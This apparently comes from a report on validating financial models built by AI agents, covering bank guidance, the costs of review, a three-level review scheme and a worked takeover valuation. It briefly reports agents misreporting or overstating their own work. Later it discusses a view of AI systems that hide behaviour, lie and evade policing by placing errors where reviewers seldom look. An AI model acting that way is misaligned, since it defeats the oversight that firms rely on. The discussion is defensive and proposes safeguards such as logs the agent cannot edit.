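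SR 26-2, the April guidance, excluded generative and agentic AI. The new framework partly fills that gap by treating some principles of model risk management as useful for agents too. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to features that traditional models lack, such as results that vary between runs and continuous vendor updates. A bank could, for example, retest an agent after each update instead of once a year. Almost every suggestion in the framework uses "may" or "could", so two banks could follow it and end up with very different controls.

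#### Approving each result or supervising the agent

The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a "human on the loop", a person monitors the system while it runs and can step in. The OCC suggests choosing between them based partly on the potential consequences and the volume of work.

Supervision suits large numbers of minor figures. Suppose an agent updates 500 rough valuations every night, 20% of them are wrong, and a reviewer who checks a wrong one has a 60% chance of spotting the error. Checking a randomly chosen valuation then has a 12% chance of revealing an error, and checking 24 will reveal at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.88²⁴). The bank would then know that the agent makes mistakes, but about 95 of the 476 unchecked valuations would still be wrong. Supervision can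 therefore justify continuing to use an agent for screening, but a large decision that relies on one of its figures needs approval by a person who has reviewed that figure.

### What a review is worth

Suppose an agent's models are wrong 20% of the time and acting on a wrong one costs $1m. Without review, the average loss is $200,000 per model. If a review catches 60% of errors, close to the average in experiments with planted errors, it saves

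0.20 × 0.60 × $1m = $120,000

A second, fully independent review catches 60% of what the first one missed:

0.20 × 0.40 × 0.60 × $1m = $48,000

An average loss of $32,000 remains after both.

The second figure is too high if the reviewers have the same blind spots. Let *b* be the share of errors that neither reviewer can see. To catch 60% of all errors, each reviewer has to catch 0.6/(1 − *b*) of the visible ones, which leaves fewer for the second to find. The second review then saves

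$200,000 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.6/(1 − *b*))

| Errors that neither reviewer can see | Saving from the second review |
|---|---|
| 0% | $48,000 |
| 10% | $40,000 |
| 20% | $30,000 |
| 30% | $17,000 |
| 40% | $0 |

At 40%, the first reviewer has already found every visible error, so the second adds nothing.

Panko's experiment with students gives a rough idea of where people fall in this table. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups of three found 83%. A shared blind spot of about 16% would produce those rates if all the other errors were equally easy to find. At 16%, the second review in the example saves about $34,000, roughly 30% less than if the reviews were fully independent. The blind spot may be larger for a misread request, because everyone who starts from the same ambiguous sentence can misread it the same way. Giving the second reviewer different material, such as the company's documents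 instead of the agent's workbook, can reduce the blind spot.

A ten-hour review at $150 an hour costs $1,500, so the first review pays for itself if a wrong figure could cost more than $12,500 (1,500/0.12). With the 16% blind spot, the second review pays for itself if a wrong figure could cost more than about $44,000. If waiting for the second review also costs the firm $10,000, that threshold rises to about $335,000.

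The error rate matters just as much. For simple work on which an agent is wrong only 2% of the time, the first review is worth its cost when more than $125,000 is at stake. On the hardest tasks, where even the best agent gets a figure wrong about half the time, that threshold falls to $5,000. A firm should therefore use the error rate it has measured on its own kind of work.

### A proposed scheme with three levels of review

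The first step is to estimate how much the firm, its customers or anyone else could lose if the figure is wrong and nobody notices. The second is to ask whether the firm would notice in time to reverse the decision. The thresholds below are rounded from the examples above, and each firm should set its own.

| Possible loss | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | Light | Light |
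| $10,000 to $300,000 | Light | Standard |
| Over $300,000 | Standard | Full |

A model needs less review when the decision it informs can be reversed, because the firm can limit its loss. For example, if a budget error would waste $120,000 over a year, a manager who compares spending with the budget every month can correct it after the firm has lost about $10,000. A valuation needs more review because a buyer may never learn that it was wrong.

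If staff will use a model repeatedly, the depth of review should depend on the total loss its errors could cause before the next review. A program that misprices each of 5,000 loans by $400 can cost $2m, even though a $400 error on one loan would justify only a light review.

| | Light review | Standard review | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Choosing which companies to study | Setting a department's yearly budget | A takeover bid, a large loan or a published forecast |
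| Reviewer | The person who made the request | A colleague | Two people who work separately |
| Independence | None | No part in the request or the build | No gain if the deal goes ahead; the validation team picks both |
| Required tests | Restate the request, trace the main inputs, compare with a benchmark | All eight tests, with a rough rebuild | All eight, a full rebuild from the source documents and a table of defensible alternatives |
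| AI review | Optional | Before the human review | Before the human review, using a different AI model from the builder's |
| Who signs | The requester | The manager who will act on the figure | The head of validation and the person who will act on the figure |

Even the light review includes restating the request, because misread requests are the most common cause of wrong figures and this check takes only minutes. The standard review adds a colleague, who is more likely than the requester to notice that a request is ambiguous.

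The AI reviewer goes first so that people don't spend their time on broken formulas. It should give them a list of faults without an overall verdict. In the programming experiment, people missed most of the defects that had passed the automatic checks, and a message that the workbook is sound could likewise lead reviewers to miss errors.

In a full review, the two reviewers should finish their lists of errors before they talk, since discussion added nothing in Panko's experiment.

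In a full review, the head of validation signs to confirm that the calculation does what the record describes and that the stated limits are complete as far as the reviewers could tell. The person who will act on the figure also signs, taking responsibility for assumptions such as the growth rate. An open objection from validation should block the model until someone more senior accepts the risk in writing and sets a date for fixing the fault. If JPMorgan had recorded a name and a deadline, it would at least have been clear who was responsible for leaving the London Whale calculations unautomated.

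Many companies have no validation team. They could ask a finance colleague from another division to do the full review, or pay an outside firm to audit the model, as lenders to infrastructure projects do.

### The record that travels with the model

A reviewer cannot run these tests with the finished workbook alone, so a record should always accompany it. The example entries describe the valuation from the first section.

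| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The exact prompt and all later instructions | "Value the equity today, using cash flow before interest" |
| Sources | The file, page and label for each input | Company forecast, "cash flow before interest", $10m |
| Assumptions | Each value, who chose it and why | 9% discount rate (requester), 2% growth (agent) |
| Agent version | The product, AI model, harness and date | Only the product and date, if it shows no version number |
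| All runs | Every result, with reasons for discarding any | $102.9m, $109.1m and $74.3m, which deducts the debt twice |
| Checks | Each test, who did it and the result | $10m more debt lowered the equity by $10m |
| Known limits | Weaknesses and unsuitable uses | Over half the value comes from cash after year ten |

The harness should save the prompts, versions and runs automatically, since agents sometimes misreport their own work. An agent can draft the lists of sources and assumptions, but a reviewer has to check them against the workbook. The reviewer also needs the list of runs, because a user can rerun an agent until it produces a convenient figure, and no test of the final workbook would reveal this.

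The record should also contain a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. Without one, a firm can approve one version of a workbook and use another. If staff change the file after approval, the reviewer needs to see only the changes, provided their effect can be predicted. For example, if the company borrows another $5m and spends it, the equity should fall by exactly $5m.

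The saved records may also need protection. Morrison Foerster notes that data governance may have to cover the new data in prompts, outputs and logs. For example, the record of a takeover valuation could reveal a secret bid, so it needs the same protection as the other deal documents.

### One valuation, first as a screen and then as a bid

Suppose a buyer asks an agent to value 50 companies and plans to study those that look worth more than their price. One of the 50 is the firm from the first section, whose equity is offered at $95m. The buyer's analyst gives each workbook a light review and marks it "for screening only".

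The correct equity value of $102.9m would put the firm on the list, but the faulty $74.3m would remove it. A light review has a fair chance of preventing this, because tracing the $8m to its source reveals the label "cash flow after interest". If the screen wrongly accepts a company, a later review can correct the mistake after a few wasted hours, but nobody looks again at a company it wrongly rejects. Here the buyer would miss a purchase worth $7.9m more than its price, although the loss would be smaller if other candidates are nearly as good.

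The buyer can easily reduce this risk by leaving a margin. If it rejects a company only when the company's value is below 75% of its price, the cut-off for this firm is $71.3m, and the firm stays on the list even with the faulty valuation. The analyst could also give a few randomly chosen rejections a standard review.

Now the buyer wants to bid $95m. The formulas have not changed, but the possible loss is far above $300,000 and a completed purchase is hard to undo. The model therefore needs a full review, and its approval for screening no longer applies.

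The first reviewer works through the eight tests on the workbook. The second builds a separate valuation from the request and the company's documents, without seeing the workbook or its result. If the two valuations are $74.3m and $102.9m, the reviewers trace the difference to the choice of cash flow. Even if both are $102.9m, they compare the result with evidence that does not depend on the company's forecast.

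They also attach the table of defensible alternatives, in which the purchase looks good at a discount rate of 8% but not at 10%. Checking can't settle which rate is right, so the head of validation can sign off on the arithmetic and the range, but the person making the bid has to explain in writing why they chose 9%. Finally, someone compares the figure in the offer letter with the approved workbook.

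This review costs about $4,200 in staff time if the first reviewer spends ten hours and the second takes as long to build the valuation as the experts in FrontierFinance took on average. If 20% of such models are wrong and a wrong one would make the buyer overpay by $5m on average, the first review saves an average of $600,000 per model and the second about $171,000, allowing for the 16% blind spot.

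A buyer who has to respond the same afternoon cannot complete the full review. It is better to make the decision easier to undo than to skip the review, for instance by making a non-binding offer that depends on further checks. A standard review is then enough for the first offer, but the full review has to be complete before the buyer signs.

### How strict should review be?

#### The case for lighter validation

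In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers, separate from the Prudential Regulation Authority's October sessions with 21 firms. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), firms' own risk departments were cautious about AI, which could delay its use. Participants disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. They suggested it came from a shortage of people who understand AI and a wish to be able to prove full compliance.

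Several participants said traditional validation would not be sustainable as agents spread, because nobody can fully trace how a complex AI model turns inputs into outputs. They also doubted that a person could keep approving everything agents do. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

They are largely right about the agent, but a reviewer can still open every formula in the workbook. Monitoring is also a poor substitute for reviewing a valuation, because most of the outcomes are many years away. The point about volume is harder to answer, because requiring a thorough check of every model will produce hurried approvals. It is more honest to assign people to the few decisions that could cause large, irreversible losses than to ask them to approve everything.

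Too much caution also has risks. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, has urged regulators to consider "the risks of not innovating", PYMNTS reports. Its main example is fraud, where criminals already use AI and each day without a better defence can cost money. A single valuation is rarely this urgent, but building it by hand takes time, and people make mistakes too.

A rough calculation shows when it is worth having people build a model, which is slower than using an agent. Suppose people's models are wrong 10% of the time and an agent's 20%, and that review catches 60% of the errors in either. The remaining errors cost an average of 4% of the possible loss with people and 8% with the agent. The agent saves about 17 hours, worth roughly $2,600, so it is the better choice when a wrong figure could cost less than about $65,000 (2,600/0.04). Above that, people are the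 better choice. The 10% is only a guess, because few studies measure how often people's models are wrong. If both made errors equally often, the agent would be the better choice whatever the possible loss. Under the original assumptions, a reviewed model from an agent is wrong 8% of the time and an unreviewed one from a person 10%, so a firm that reviews only its agents' work may face more risk from the models its people build.

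#### The case for treating agents as untrusted staff

Others think normal review is too trusting. Mannix (2026) argues in *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust* that the uncertainty built into generative AI calls for a more adversarial approach. Alexander Sokol, founder of the risk technology company CompatibL, goes further. In Energy Risk's *Treat AI models as would-be hackers, says quant*, he describes an "adversarial model risk" in which an AI system hides its behaviour, lies and disrupts attempts to police it.

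The evidence on financial models supports the precautions better than the diagnosis. Agents sometimes overstate their success, but most of the wrong figures on MBABench-2.0 came from misreadings and poor judgement, and the agents rarely hid anything in a workbook. For the $8m in the faulty valuation, the same label exposes the error whatever the motive.

Reviewers would catch fewer errors if an agent hid them deliberately. Accidental errors occur where the work is difficult, but a system trying to avoid detection would put them where reviewers seldom look, so detection rates from experiments with ordinary mistakes would be too optimistic. Some protections take so little work that a bank can use them in any case, such as keeping logs the agent cannot edit, giving it read-only access to source files and varying which cells reviewers trace. Investigating every workbook for deliberate deception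 would take far more work, and nothing found in agent-built financial models so far justifies it.

#### The case for binding rules

The strongest argument for binding rules is that voluntary review depends on people who may gain from skipping it. A deal team earns its bonus when the deal closes, while shareholders or customers bear much of the loss if the valuation was wrong. State attorneys general want Congress to be stricter than the federal agencies have been. An American Banker opinion piece critical of SR 26-2 cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them.

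However, detailed rules could quickly become outdated. Newsroom America reports that the OCC itself plans to update its framework regularly. Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables also complained that differences between countries' rules already raised costs and slowed adoption. A duty to review would not have been enough at JPMorgan, where the review took place but the bank overrode its findings. Harker's view that examiners already have usable tools is more persuasive for banks than for company finance departments or private buyers, which have no examiners.

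Some requirements would still apply when AI models change. A rule could require firms to keep the record described above for high-stakes models and to name the person who approved each one, without prescribing any particular test. Firms would need vendors' help to do this. Several participants at the roundtables suggested that the Bank of England bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for AI suppliers. A visible version number would be a sensible first requirement.
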